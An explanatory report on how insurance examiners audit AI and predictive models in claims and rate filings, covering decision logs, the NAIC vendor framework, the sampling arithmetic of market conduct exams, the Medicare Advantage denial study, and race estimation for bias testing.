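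In the code, an examiner could find the line that turns a blank into "no treatment" and check whether it affects other fields. The training data might explain why the model puts so much weight on that field. An examiner can read the weights of a simple regression, because they are the formula, but reading the billions of weights in a large language model would not explain why it denied a claim. A copy of the weights is still worth having because a department could run the model without the insurer's help. Even with complete access to the model, the examiner could learn how employees use its recommendations only from claim files and interviews. The Supplement doesn't request the code, the weights or the training data itself.

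Logs and new test cases would probably be enough for most claims examinations. Examiners can find patterns worth investigating in the logs, then run new cases through the model to learn what causes those patterns. An insurer will also agree to this more readily than to handing over its source code, since neither logs nor test cases let anyone copy the model.

### Predictive models in rate filings

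Regulators look more closely at pricing models. Property and casualty insurers file their rates and underwriting rules with the states, as each state's law requires, and specialists review the models behind them. These models are often generalized linear models (GLMs), in which each variable has a coefficient that determines how much it raises or lowers the price.

In a common form of GLM, the insurer converts each coefficient into a factor and multiplies the factors together. Suppose the base premium for car insurance is $800, the coefficient for a recent accident is 0.35, and the coefficient for a good credit-based score is −0.20. The accident factor is e (about 2.718) raised to the power 0.35, or 1.42, so a driver with a recent accident pays about $1,135. The credit factor, calculated the same way, is 0.82. A driver with both a recent accident and a good score pays $800 × 1.42 × 0.82,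 or about $930.

A reviewer can use these numbers to check whether each variable works in a plausible direction. A factor that lowered the premium for drivers with accidents, for example, would need an explanation. The reviewer can also check whether the insurer charges what its model supports. Suppose the accident coefficient has a standard error of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.25 to 0.45, which gives factors from 1.29 to 1.57. If the insurer files a factor of 1.60, it is charging drivers with accidents more than its data justify, and the reviewer can ask why. Examiners of claims models can rarely compare a company's evidence with its decision this directly.

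The formula still doesn't show whether the insurer's billing system applies the filed factors correctly. To find that out, the reviewer has to check actual policies. More complex models, such as those that combine hundreds of decision trees, have no short list of coefficients, so the reviewer has to rely on charts and tests of how the price changes with each variable. A variable may also be the output of another model. For example, a home insurer might use a vendor's score for the condition of a roof, calculated from aerial photographs. The reviewer can see that a bad score multiplies the premium by 1.3, but not how the vendor calculated the score. If the vendor's software mistakes solar panels for damage, the reviewer can't tell from the filed formula.

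A claims model does not set a rate, so a rate filing would not normally include it. Regulators may therefore study each coefficient of a model that raises a premium by $50 but see only a description of one that denies coverage for a $20,000 operation.

### Reproducing a decision from March

Examiners usually arrive after a model has been used, so they need to know what it did at the time. Suppose the insurer in the spinal scan example denied a claim on March 12 and updated its model on June 3. The customer complained, and in September an examiner asks the insurer why it denied the claim. The model gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 and recommends denial at or above a threshold. In March the claim's score was 0.71 and the threshold was 0.70. The table lists the records the insurer needs to have kept.

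| Record | What the insurer must have kept | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every value and document the model received, including blanks and data from vendors | The claim record now includes therapy notes that arrived in April, so a rerun starts from different facts |
| Model version | An exact version identifier and a copy that still runs | Only the June version is available, and it scores the claim at 0.58 |
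| Prompt (generative models) | The full instructions, with any policy text that the system added | Staff reworded the instructions in April, but the model's version number stayed the same |
| Threshold and settings | The cutoff of 0.70, and any settings that control randomness | The insurer has since raised the cutoff to 0.80, and nobody can say when |
| Output | The score of 0.71, or the model's full answer | The examiner can't tell whether a rerun matches the original |
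| Human action | Who made the decision and when, what they had on the screen, and whether they changed the recommendation | The examiner can't tell whether the adjuster ever saw the therapy notes |

If these records exist, the examiner can separate the effects of the two changes. Either change alone would have reversed the denial, because the March model's score of 0.71 is below the new threshold of 0.80, and the June model's score of 0.58 is below the old threshold of 0.70. The examiner can then ask for every earlier claim with a score from 0.70 up to 0.80. The insurer denied those claims under a threshold it later abandoned, and it may owe some of those customers money.

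If the insurer kept only the June model, it can truthfully tell the examiner that its system approves the claim, but that doesn't explain why the insurer denied the claim in March.

Generative models' outputs are harder to reproduce, because a rerun with the same version, prompt and inputs may produce different words or a different recommendation. If the examiner runs the March claim 20 times and the model recommends denial in 14, the original outcome depended partly on chance. That would be a serious finding, since two customers with identical claims could have received different answers. The examiner also needs the logged output, because no rerun can establish what the model wrote on March 12.

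Exhibit C would not help much with this case. It covers only models in use, so in September it would describe the June version. The examiner could work out from the release date that an earlier version made the decision, but would have to request that version's records separately.

Records may be gone by the time an examination begins. If an insurer deletes its logs after 90 days, it deletes the log for March 12 on June 10, before a customer complains in July. Two more months of logs could be lost during the 60-day notice period before an examination. The department should therefore tell the insurer at first contact to stop deleting model records, before settling the scope of the examination.

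A vendor can also withdraw a model that the insurer never had a copy of. DeMarco gave regulators the example of a model that could no longer be exported outside the United States. An insurer that rents a model over the internet could suddenly lose the ability to rerun its past decisions. It can protect itself by storing the inputs and outputs on its own systems and by asking the vendor to keep old versions available for a fixed period.

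### When the model belongs to a vendor

In August 2026, Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania's insurance department told the NAIC's working group on third-party data and models that the state had received 7,000 property and casualty rate filings and that its insurers don't have access to vendors' data sets and model details. The NAIC minutes also record Lindsey Klarkowski of NAMIC saying that members had not reported trouble getting information from vendors. Both may be right, since an insurer that gets the summary it asked a vendor for has no trouble to report, even though the summary may not be what a regulator needs.

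Vendors have a commercial reason to keep their methods secret. If a company that sells roof scores revealed its method to a customer, the customer could build its own version or pass the method to a competitor. Disclosing the method to an insurance department is less risky because the department doesn't compete with the vendor, provided it can keep the information confidential.

Contracts are another obstacle. In the 2023 Model Bulletin, the NAIC suggested audit rights only where they are available, and a small insurer has little leverage over a large vendor. The NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), a draft published in July, makes insurers responsible for securing contractual access to the information they need and for giving regulators access. Insurers with existing contracts can't meet that responsibility until they renegotiate. Kristen Abbott of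 APCIA asked the working group to consider transition periods and the treatment of older models.

An insurer that can't trace the training data of a general-purpose model can still log all of the model's inputs and outputs, and it can submit new cases at any time. An examiner can therefore get the two most useful kinds of access, logs and testing, through the insurer and without the vendor's cooperation, unless the contract forbids such testing. The insurer is responsible for keeping the logs, even when a vendor supplies the model. In the spinal scan example, an examiner could discover that a blank field leads to a denial without seeing the training data, but would need that data to explain where the behavior came from or to judge whether it might appear in untested situations.

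### The NAIC's framework for vendors

The working group set out to deal with vendors directly. Its first draft, the NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), appeared in December 2025 and covered any function with a direct impact on consumers, including claims, marketing and fraud detection. The life insurers' association, ACLI, objected in its comment letter, *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (Gyger and Bayerle, 2026), that a compulsory framework was unnecessary because the Model Bulletin already gave guidance on vendors. But that guidance is addressed to insurers and does not put regulators in direct contact with the companies that build the models.

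At a meeting in March 2026, the group agreed to start with a registry focused on governance and a national framework for pricing and underwriting, according to an NAIC summary. The July draft follows that plan and covers only property and casualty insurance. Jason Lapham of Colorado, who chairs the group, said vendors' models are common and consequential in these areas and that states already have experience reviewing them. Claims and other functions may follow in later phases.

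Under the July draft, vendors could choose to register with the NAIC. A registered vendor would describe how it governs its data and models, list the insurers that buy them, and commit to answering regulators' questions by set deadlines. Regulators could ask for input and output specifications, test results, change logs and audit trails. With a change log, an examiner could establish which version of a roof-scoring model was in use in March. Vendors would also have to report material changes to a model, including its withdrawal. The draft does not define "material", and commenters asked for an objective definition, since a vendor might consider an update minor even if it reverses decisions for thousands of homes.

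Registration may not be fully voluntary in practice. If an insurer uses a vendor's data or model for pricing or underwriting, it must be in a rate filing, either the insurer's or the vendor's own. If the vendor doesn't give a regulator the information requested, the regulator may prohibit insurers from using the product anywhere in the state. APCIA argued that insurers should not lose valuable tools because a vendor declines to take part. Bryan Rehor of ZestyAI, which sells property analytics, supported most of the draft but wanted a materiality threshold, written notice and time to fix the problem before any ban. Those protections are sensible, but without the possibility of a ban, the regulator would again be asking insurers for details they don't have, as McKenney was at the start.

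The draft doesn't define what it means to file a model. A table of coefficients would be enough for a GLM, but filing a neural network could mean submitting anything from a technical summary to the code and weights. Each state would decide under its own filing rules, so the same vendor might disclose much more in one state than in another.

Vendors objected most clearly to the annual attestation, in which a senior leader would certify that the vendor's data and models comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them. Laura Panesso of ISO Verisk and Rehor both pointed out that a vendor may not know or control how an insurer uses its product. For example, an insurer could lawfully use a roof score to decide whether to send an inspector, but break the law by using the same score to cancel policies automatically. Wanchin Chou of Connecticut replied that regulators want vendors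 to sign off on their work because industry has far more staff than the departments do. The staffing gap is real, but an attestation doesn't give an examiner any evidence. Under Rehor's alternative, the vendor would attest to the product as licensed and the insurer would answer for its use, so each company would at least be responsible for something it controls.

Confidentiality is also a weak point. The NAIC is not subject to open records laws, but the states are, and some may need new statutes to protect vendors' information. The NAIC would share material that a vendor marks confidential only with states that can keep it confidential, so some regulators might never see it. Central storage also creates a security risk. At the August committee meeting, Michael Yaworsky of Florida said the NAIC had experienced a cybersecurity event several weeks earlier, and he arranged a security review of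 a different portal the NAIC was planning. A registry that holds many vendors' trade secrets would be an attractive target and deserves a similar review.

The framework's requirements for insurers are also in tension. McKenney said that regulators want insurers to understand the models they use, but also that the registry would let vendors give regulators information they withhold from insurers. Under the draft, the insurer remains fully responsible for the result and must validate the model for its own business. It can do part of this validation without the vendor's confidential information. For example, it could send inspectors to 500 roofs, compare their findings with the vendor's scores, and find the solar panel error without learning anything about the software. An examiner should ask to see that comparison.

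It is unclear how far the draft applies to general-purpose models. The draft defines an underwriting model as one designed to inform or automate an insurer's decisions, and developers of general-purpose models could say that theirs are not designed for that. But the draft's definition of data includes the output of other vendors' models, and Lapham told the group in July that this covers chains of models. So if a roof-scoring company uses a general-purpose model to interpret photographs, the model's developer might count as a data vendor. It would then be expected to document an auditable history of its data, and few developers of such models could do that in the way an insurance regulator has in mind.

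Some objections concerned duplication. NAMIC wanted the group to examine existing state practices first, and Scott Harrison of the American InsurTech Council doubted that a registry was the best approach. Vendors in Iowa and other states currently file as "advisory organizations", a category that Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, described as a poor fit. He has to decide whether to revoke those registrations or find an alternative. Arizona has created a separate category for data and model vendors. Without a common framework, other states will probably keep devising their own solutions.

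The group received eleven comment letters on the July draft and hoped to finish it in the fall. The NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026) page lists a November 16 meeting, but the result is unconfirmed. According to Insurance Journal, California is surveying insurers about AI, including the role of vendors, with answers due December 30, and a public workshop on December 15 will cover insurers' responsibility for technology that vendors supply.

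The July draft would not help an examiner with a vendor's model for denying health claims. The department could try to examine the vendor directly, but a vendor in another state might contest that for months. It would be quicker to ask the insurer for its logs, have it run new cases through the vendor's system, and hold it responsible for any denial it can't explain.

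## What a sample of files can detect

A large insurer may decide more claims in a week than its examiners could read in a year, so the examiners read a sample. They check each file against the law and the policy, and use the results to estimate how often the insurer makes mistakes. This method reliably detects common errors but usually misses rare ones, unless the examiner has some idea of where to look.

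### From a population to an error rate

The examiner first defines the population, meaning all the files that the conclusion will cover. "All claims for spinal scans that the insurer denied in 2025" is a usable definition because anyone can tell whether a given file belongs. An error rate among these denied claims doesn't apply to paid ones. It describes all the denied claims only if the list from which the sample is drawn is complete, so the examiner has to check for missing records before sampling.

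Next the examiner draws files at random, usually giving each one the same chance of selection. An insurer that chose the files itself could leave out the embarrassing ones, and an examiner who took the first hundred files from January would learn nothing about a model installed in June. The Missouri Department of Insurance's *Market Conduct Examination* (2008), a chapter of state rules, called for a "true random selection from the group as a whole", not one so limited by place, type or period that it gives a false picture. It also allowed a census, in which examiners check every file. The department now lists the sampling rule as rescinded in July 2019, but the rule is still a sensible way to judge a sample.

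Some examiners choose a sample by taking files at a fixed interval from a list, such as every hundredth file. The samples in the Arizona Department of Insurance's *Report of Target Market Conduct Examination of National General Insurance Company* (2020) were "systematically selected", which usually means this method. This method works about as well as a random draw unless the order of the list is related to the errors. For example, if an insurer's system assigned claims to ten adjusters in rotation, every hundredth claim would belong to the same adjuster.

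For each file, the examiner then checks when the claim arrived, when the insurer decided it, what reason the insurer gave, and whether the policy supports that reason. If something looks wrong, the insurer normally gets a chance to explain before the examiner counts an error. The share of sampled files with errors is the estimated error rate for the whole population.

The Oregon Division of Financial Regulation's *Market Conduct Examination Reproductive Health Equity Act of Aetna Life Insurance Company* (2023) reports on Aetna's compliance with an Oregon law that requires health plans to cover listed services, such as contraception and pregnancy tests, without charging a deductible or copayment. Examiners working for the state used software to draw random samples from three groups of Aetna's claims for 2019 and 2020.

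| Type of claim | Population | Files read | Files with errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid medical claims | 4,929 | 108 | 26 | 24% |
| Denied medical claims | 1,881 | 105 | 35 | 33% |
| Denied prescription claims | 312 | 76 | 28 | 37% |

If 24% of all the paid claims contained errors, Aetna mishandled about 1,190 of them. Another random sample would have produced a somewhat different rate, and a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 33%, or roughly 840 to 1,620 claims. The width of that interval depends mostly on how many files the examiners read, and hardly at all on the total number of claims, as long as the sample is a small part of that total. A sample of 108 files would have estimated the error rate among 490,000 claims nearly as precisely as it did among 4,929.

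Error rates like these depend on what the examiners counted. They treated a claim as denied if Aetna had denied any part of it, and then counted an error anywhere in the claim, so the 33% in the table is not the share of denials that were wrong. They also counted each file once, however many violations it contained. The 26 faulty paid claims contained 78 violations, so counting violations would have tripled the figure. Error rates also don't measure how much customers lost, which examiners have to work out separately. The underpayments in the denied sample came to only $2,524.68, about $72 for each faulty claim.

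The files also led the examiners to the causes of errors. Aetna's software rejected prescription refills as "too soon" if the patient had used less than 75% of the previous supply. That rule may catch misuse of other drugs, but Oregon requires insurers to pay for 12-month refills of contraceptives, and all 28 prescription errors were denials of this kind. According to the Oregon Division of Financial Regulation, Aetna also restricted coverage of pregnancy tests performed in emergency rooms, although the law has no such restriction. The examiners identified these causes from the claims and Aetna's answers to their questions, without needing to read the code. They could do so because the software was fairly consistent, and a billing code that led to an improper charge in one file usually did so in others.

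### Tolerances of 7% and 10%

The NAIC's handbook sets the usual error tolerances at 7% for claims and 10% for other trade practices. The Missouri Department of Insurance's *Order of the Director* (2014), which adopted an examination of Cameron Mutual Insurance Company, confirms both figures. The examiners presumed that an error rate above the tolerance indicated a general business practice. They did not apply the tolerances to laws without a general business practice test.

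Even when an error rate is below the tolerance, the errors still matter to the customers they affect. Examiners found that Cameron might not have told three drivers about a benefit of $15 a day for transportation while their cars were being repaired. Cameron agreed to contact all three and to pay the benefit, with 9% interest, to any it hadn't told. It had more often left out title and processing fees when it paid for wrecked cars, and it agreed to review every such collision claim since January 2007. It also paid $62,500, though it disputed some of the findings.

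In the second remedy, the sample showed a fault, and a search of all the records was to identify the customers owed money. Examiners of AI systems should divide the work the same way. Once they know that a model denies claims when a field is blank, they don't need to estimate how many customers were affected, because the insurer can list every claim where that field is blank.

States can choose other tolerances. Arizona's examiners generally considered a standard met if fewer than 5% of the files had errors, so National General passed a standard on payment plans with errors in 2 of 50 car insurance renewals (4%). The examiners allowed no errors for procedures and forms, so the company failed another standard over a single claim that it denied for misrepresentation but did not report as suspected fraud.

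The word "generally" gave the examiners some discretion. They checked six groups of policies for billing notices with improper payment terms. According to the Arizona Department of Insurance, four groups, with error rates of 12% or more, did not meet the standard. The list of failures leaves out the other two groups, although their rates of 6% and 8% were also above the 5% threshold. This may have been a mistake, or the examiners may have treated the threshold as a guide. Either way, the insurer couldn't have predicted the result from the published rule.

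A tolerance also does not set an acceptable level of harm. An insurer that wrongly denies 7% of 60,000 claims has harmed 4,200 customers and is still within the tolerance. A pass applies only to the standard that the examiners tested. Claims Journal reported in 2009 that BrickStreet Mutual, a West Virginia insurer, had passed every claims standard in an examination. The same examination found that the insurer had misapplied its approved underwriting and rating rules, which a review of claims files alone would have missed. The state ordered it to refund $18.1 million to more than 6,000 policyholders.

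### The chance of finding an error

If a share p of all files is wrong, a file drawn at random is correct with probability 1 − p. If the examiner draws n files from a large population, all of them are correct with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

A sample of n files has a 95% chance of including at least one error when (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the examiner needs roughly 3/p files.

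| Share of decisions that are wrong | Chance that 100 files include an error | Files needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (1%) | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) | 1% | 29,956 |

At 20 minutes a file, an examiner would need about 100 hours to read 299 files, and about five years of full-time work to read 29,956. Examiners therefore can't realistically read a large enough random sample to find an error that affects one decision in 10,000, even though a system that makes ten million decisions a year would make that error a thousand times.

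The same arithmetic limits what an examiner can conclude from a clean sample. If 100 random files contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of files). For an insurer with 60,000 denied claims, 3% would be 1,800 wrong denials. An examiner who reports finding no errors in 100 files should publish the upper limit alongside that result, because readers may take it to mean much more than it does.

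The formula assumes the examiner recognizes every error. If examiners notice only 80% of errors, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100 files at a 1% error rate drops from 63% to 55%. The formula also slightly understates the chance when the sample is a large part of a small population. Oregon's examiners read 76 of 312 denied prescription claims. If only three of the 312 had been wrong, the formula would give a 52% chance of finding at least one, and an exact calculation 57%.

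Finding one error is easier than showing that a company exceeds a tolerance. Under a rule that allows 7 errors in a sample of 100 files, a company that gets 10% of its files wrong will still pass by chance about 21% of the time. The rule can also be unfair to companies, since one with a true error rate of 5%, within the tolerance, will fail about 13% of the time.

Reading more files reduces both risks. With 400 files and 28 errors allowed, the company with a 10% error rate passes only about 2% of the time. A lower tolerance also catches more bad companies. With 50 files and a limit of 5%, as in Arizona, a company passes with up to two errors. A company with a 10% error rate would pass about 11% of the time, roughly half as often as under the 7-in-100 rule, even though examiners read half as many files. But more good companies fail. A company with a 2% error rate would fail about 8% of the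 time.

None of this matters much when the results are as clear as Oregon's. If Aetna's true error rate on paid claims had been 7%, the chance of finding 26 errors in 108 files would have been less than one in a million. Sample size matters most when the sample's error rate is close to the tolerance, so an examiner who finds 6 or 8 errors in 100 files should read more before concluding anything.

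### Drawing files from a suspect group

An examiner who knows where to look is much more likely to find an error. Suppose an insurer has denied 60,000 claims, of which 1,200 (2%) arrived by fax. If a model's recommendation was wrong for half of the faxed claims and none of the others, then 600 denials are wrong, or 1% of the total.

A random sample of 100 files will contain about two faxed claims, and 13% of such samples will contain none. The examiner has a 63% chance of finding at least one wrong denial, but one or two errors in 100 files are far below a 7% tolerance, so the insurer would still pass. If the examiner instead draws 10 files from the faxed claims alone, the chance of finding an error is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%. About five of the 10 claims will have been wrongly denied, which is too many to dismiss as isolated mistakes.

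Examiners can combine the two approaches by stratified sampling. They divide the population into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each, taking a larger share of the files in the groups that worry them. To estimate the overall error rate, they have to weight each group's error rate by its share of the population. If the examiner reads 10 faxed claims and finds errors in five, then reads 90 others and finds none, the raw error rate is 5%. But faxed claims are only 2% of the population, so the estimated overall rate is 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 0%, or 1%.

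Some groups are obvious choices for separate review because the law gives those patients special protection or because a wrong denial would do serious harm. The Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Market Conduct Examination Report* (2025), on four Aetna companies, contains separate reviews of claims for autism, emergency care, ambulances, substance use, mental health, opioid addiction treatment and newborns. A general sample might have included only a file or two from some of these categories.

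For an AI system, the best groups to sample are based on how the model works. With the spinal scan model, an examiner would start with denied claims where the field for previous treatment was blank. Other candidates are claims decided in the first weeks after an update, claims with scores just above the threshold for denial, and claims that an employee approved within seconds. A cluster of complaints can also point to a group, but it will include only people who knew how to complain.

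Targeting depends on the examiner's guess about the fault and on the columns in the data. If no column identifies which claims arrived by fax, the examiner can't sample those claims separately. So an examiner shouldn't take every file from suspect groups. A smaller random sample of the remaining files gives some protection against faults that nobody suspected, and it is the only part of the work that can show whether the examiner targeted the right groups.

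### What one file can and cannot show

The calculations so far assume that an examiner can recognize a wrong decision by reading the file. This is true if the file contains all the evidence and a rule outside the model defines the right answer. An examiner can identify a missed deadline from two dates and the legal limit. They can identify a denial that contradicts the policy from the policy, the medical record and the letter to the customer. Under Missouri's 2008 rules, a price counted as an error if it differed by more than $5 from the price given by the insurer's filed rates, so an examiner could check it with a calculator.

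Missing information in a file can also be an error. Cameron often failed to record the age of damaged property when it reduced a payment for wear. The Missouri Department of Insurance treated this as a violation in itself, because nobody can check the reduction without knowing the age. The equivalent for an AI system would be a file that contains a model's recommendation but no record of the inputs.

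Some discrimination is also visible in a single file. Arizona's examiners found that National General had applied a surcharge for military customers to three policies, and cited this as unfair discrimination. The surcharge was a separate step in the premium calculation. If a model had raised the same customers' prices through a combination of address, job history and vehicle type, the examiners would have had no such step to find, and each variable might have looked reasonable.

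Examiners often cannot detect a biased score by reading files one at a time. Suppose that a fair payment for a damaged bumper is anywhere from $1,800 to $2,200. A model proposes about $1,850 for drivers in one neighborhood and about $2,150 for drivers in another, for the same damage. An examiner could read every file from both neighborhoods and pass all of them, because each payment is within the fair range. The examiner would find the bias only by comparing payments between the two neighborhoods.

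Other faults stay hidden because the file lacks something to compare the decision with. An examiner can't tell what an AI system's summary of a medical record left out without the original record and enough time to read it. A generative model may deny a claim that it would have approved on another run, but the file holds only the denial. If a customer is wrongly told that a treatment isn't covered and never files a claim, there is no claim file to examine.

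Even when a file is complete, experts can disagree about it. Two doctors may read the same record and reach different conclusions about whether a patient needed a scan. Reviewers in a large federal study of denials faced this problem.

### The 2022 study of Medicare Advantage denials

In Medicare Advantage, the federal government pays private insurers a fixed amount per member to provide coverage under Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people. An insurer keeps more of that money if it denies more care. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) measured how often insurers denied requests that met Medicare's rules. The office is the US health department's internal watchdog, not an insurance regulator. It followed the same basic method as a state examiner but used more doctors.

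The office chose 15 of the largest insurers, which covered nearly 80% of people in the program, and collected a list of all 282,830 denials they issued from June 1 to June 7, 2019. Some denials refused to authorize care in advance, and the others refused to pay for care already delivered. The office divided the list into seven strata by kind of denial and by how many denials the insurer had issued, then drew 250 files of each kind. It later removed 70 files that did not belong in the study, such as duplicates and requests for extras that Medicare doesn't cover. That left 247 authorization files and 183 payment files.

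Specialists in medical billing checked all 430 against the coverage and billing rules. In 162 cases, the answer depended on whether the patient needed the care, so a doctor also read the medical record. If that doctor thought the care was necessary, or was unsure and wanted to discuss it, a panel of three doctors had to reach agreement. If the first doctor thought the care was unnecessary, the office accepted the denial on that opinion alone. This difference favored the insurers and probably made the estimates a little low.

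The office estimated that 13.3% of the authorization denials (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%), or about 1,631 in one week, were for requests that met Medicare's rules. For payment denials, the estimate was 18.1% (11.7% to 26.8%), or about 28,949 claims. Both intervals lie above the 7% threshold that state examiners use for claims, but the comparison is loose because these figures combine 15 companies under federal rules.

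The payment interval is wide partly because the files have very unequal weights. One insurer had issued 150,405 of the payment denials, but the office took only 70 files from it, to limit the burden on the company. Each of those files therefore represented about 2,149 denials, while a file from the five insurers with the fewest payment denials represented 140. Only 31 of the 70 files were eligible, and one more error among them would have raised the overall estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. With hindsight, reading more files from that company would have improved the estimate most.

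Expert review worked here because a careful reader could see the errors. One insurer refused a walker (about $112) to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare's rule has no such limit, and the doctors found that the patient couldn't walk safely with only a cane. Another insurer denied a coverage request for lack of information after asking for records of the patient's earlier treatment that were already in its file. A coded data extract would have listed both as ordinary denials.

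Some of the standards were less clear. Medicare's manual says insurers' own medical criteria may be "no more restrictive" than its coverage policies. Officials told the HHS Office of Inspector General that insurers could add evidence-based criteria that did not "contradict" the policies. An insurer that required an X-ray before a CT scan might have broken the rule as written in the manual but followed it as the officials described it. The reviewers could establish that the patient needed the scan, but not whether the government would consider the denial improper. The 13% figure is therefore the share of denied requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, not necessarily the share of denials that were illegal.

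The study also shows that a reviewer who looked only at successful appeals would have missed most of the wrongly denied authorizations. In the sample, insurers reversed every wrongful denial that someone appealed. But the office estimated that they had reversed only 343 of the 1,631 wrongful denials within three months, about one in five.

The office recommended that Medicare's auditors consider targeting the kinds of care with a history of improper denials, since a targeted sample is more likely to contain such denials. Medicare's managers agreed to update their audit instructions but did not indicate whether they would target particular services. Their existing audits included a sample of denials but did not produce an error rate, so the public couldn't have learned from those audits how common improper denials were.

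The study established much less about the insurers' software. It found that programming errors caused some of the payment denials. One insurer's system was supposed to send claims from providers with several tax numbers to an employee, but instead it picked the wrong number, which made an in-network physical therapist appear to be out of network. The insurer discovered the fault after the office requested the file, paid the $108, and reported that the same error might have affected 163 other claims. One file exposed the fault, but the explanation and the count of 163 came from the insurer, and the reviewers did not test the software.

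The office also couldn't estimate what share of wrong denials came from software. Each stratum had too few errors to project the causes to the whole population, so the office could only describe the causes it found in the sample. It also couldn't compare individual insurers or say whether a particular product denied more care than its competitors.

A reader of the medical denials could not necessarily tell whether software had played any part. In one file, an insurer's medical director refused a spinal scan for a 91-year-old with worsening back pain because the patient had not completed six weeks of treatment. The reviewers could see that Medicare has no six-week rule and that the patient needed the scan. But the refusal would have read the same whether the director had applied the rule from memory or approved a computer's recommendation. To tell these apart, an examiner would need the model's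 recommendation, the model's version and the time the director spent on the file. If the office had requested those three items with each of the 247 authorization files, it could have estimated separate error rates for denials with and without a model's recommendation.

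## What a review of outcomes can detect

An examiner can detect some faults, such as lower payments for the same damage in one neighborhood, only by comparing results across many decisions. This kind of outcome review may cover complaints, denial rates, appeals or differences between groups. It can start from the insurer's results, without access to the model, so it is the cheapest way for a department to watch a whole market. However, the model is only one possible cause of a bad result.

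### Complaints and yearly filings

Departments usually divide an insurer's complaints by its number of policies, so that a large company doesn't look worse just because of its size. Small counts still vary a lot by chance. If an insurer had 20 complaints about denials last year and 27 this year, the increase is about one standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so it may be due to chance. An increase from 20 to 40 is about 2.6 standard errors, which is enough to justify a call to the company.

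Customers rarely know that a model was involved, so few complain about one. New York's insurance regulator has tried to change this. According to Alston & Bird's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Final Guidance to Insurers* (2024), insurers should tell applicants whether they use AI in underwriting or pricing, whether they use outside data, and how to ask which data led to the decision. They should also keep records of complaints about these systems for the department. An applicant who learns that a vendor's file lists a bankruptcy she never had can report that error, which is much more useful to an examiner than a complaint only that her premium is too high.

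The yearly market conduct filings are useful for comparing companies. Suppose most health insurers in a state deny between 9% and 13% of in-network claims, and one denies 24% after denying 12% the year before. The department should ask that company what changed. The cause may be harmless, such as a change in the mix of claims. An insurer that denies 5% of routine claims and 30% of claims for scans will have an overall denial rate of 10% if scans are a fifth of its claims, and 15% if they are two fifths. The examiner has to compare denial rates for the same kinds of claims before suspecting a new model. That comparison usually needs claim-level data, because the filed totals don't separate decisions that involved a model from the rest.

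### What appeals leave open

Appeals don't show what share of all denials were wrong, though they seem to offer a better measure because someone has looked at the decision a second time. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials in a year, customers appeal 1,000 of them, and the insurer overturns 800. We can't conclude from these figures that 80% of the denials were wrong, or that only 0.8% were.

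Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the examiner knows whether the denial was right in only 1,000 cases. The insurer wrongly denied 800 claims (0.8%) if the other 99,000 denials were all correct, and 99,800 (99.8%) if they were all wrong. The examiner can't narrow that range without some assumption about the people who did not appeal.

People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, so the denials that nobody appealed should be wrong no more than 80% of the time. This assumption lowers the upper limit on the error rate from 99.8% to 80%, which is still useless for deciding whether to act.

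Reading some of the unappealed files helps far more. If an examiner draws 300 of them at random and finds 30 wrong denials (10%), the estimate for all 100,000 denials is about 10.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 15%. A few weeks of reading would narrow an almost unlimited range to one a regulator can use. The federal study of Medicare Advantage denials also relied on reading files rather than on appeals.

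Appeal data are better for spotting changes. If the insurer overturned 40% of appealed denials each month through June and 80% from July, the denials have probably changed, and a model update in late June would be an obvious possible cause. Even this comparison assumes that the same sorts of people kept appealing. An insurer could halve its appeals by making its denial letter harder to understand, and its record would appear to improve.

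### Estimating race from a name and an address

To compare approval rates between racial groups, an examiner needs to know which applicants belong to which group, and insurers often don't record race. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, a 2023 draft for life insurers, would have had them estimate it with a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). The method combines census figures on surnames and neighborhoods with separate data on first names. For each group, it multiplies three numbers:

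P(group | surname) × P(first name | group) × P(neighborhood | group)

For each group, the method multiplies the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to the group, the frequency of the applicant's first name within the group, and the share of the group's members who live in the applicant's neighborhood. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products to estimate the probability that the applicant belongs to each group. The table uses invented figures for one applicant and the draft's four categories. Its first-name and neighborhood figures are relative to those for White people.

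| Group | Share of people with the surname | First name | Neighborhood | Product | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 14% |
| Black | 30% | 3 | 4 | 3.60 | 83% |
| Hispanic | 5% | 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 2% |
| Asian Pacific Islander | 5% | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1% |

Based on the surname alone, this applicant is probably White, but based on all three pieces of information, the applicant is probably Black. If the same person moved to a neighborhood where White people were three times as concentrated as every other group, the estimate would become 64% White and 32% Black. The method therefore tends to misclassify Black people who live in mostly White areas and White people who live in mostly Black areas.

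The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) warned Colorado that insurers could reach different conclusions from the same applications, depending on which census they used and how they converted each applicant's race probabilities into group counts. For example, one insurer might count the applicant in the table as Black, while another might count the same person as 0.83 of a Black applicant and 0.14 of a White one. In a second letter, the Academy (2024) added that the available data sets and methods have many flaws that companies need to understand before choosing among them.

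These errors can hide a real gap. Suppose an insurer approves 62% of 9,000 applicants in group A and 53% of 1,000 in group B, but the method assigns 200 people from each group to the other. If the misplaced people are typical of their own groups, the measured approval rates will be 61.8% and 54.8%, and the measured gap will be 7 points instead of 9.

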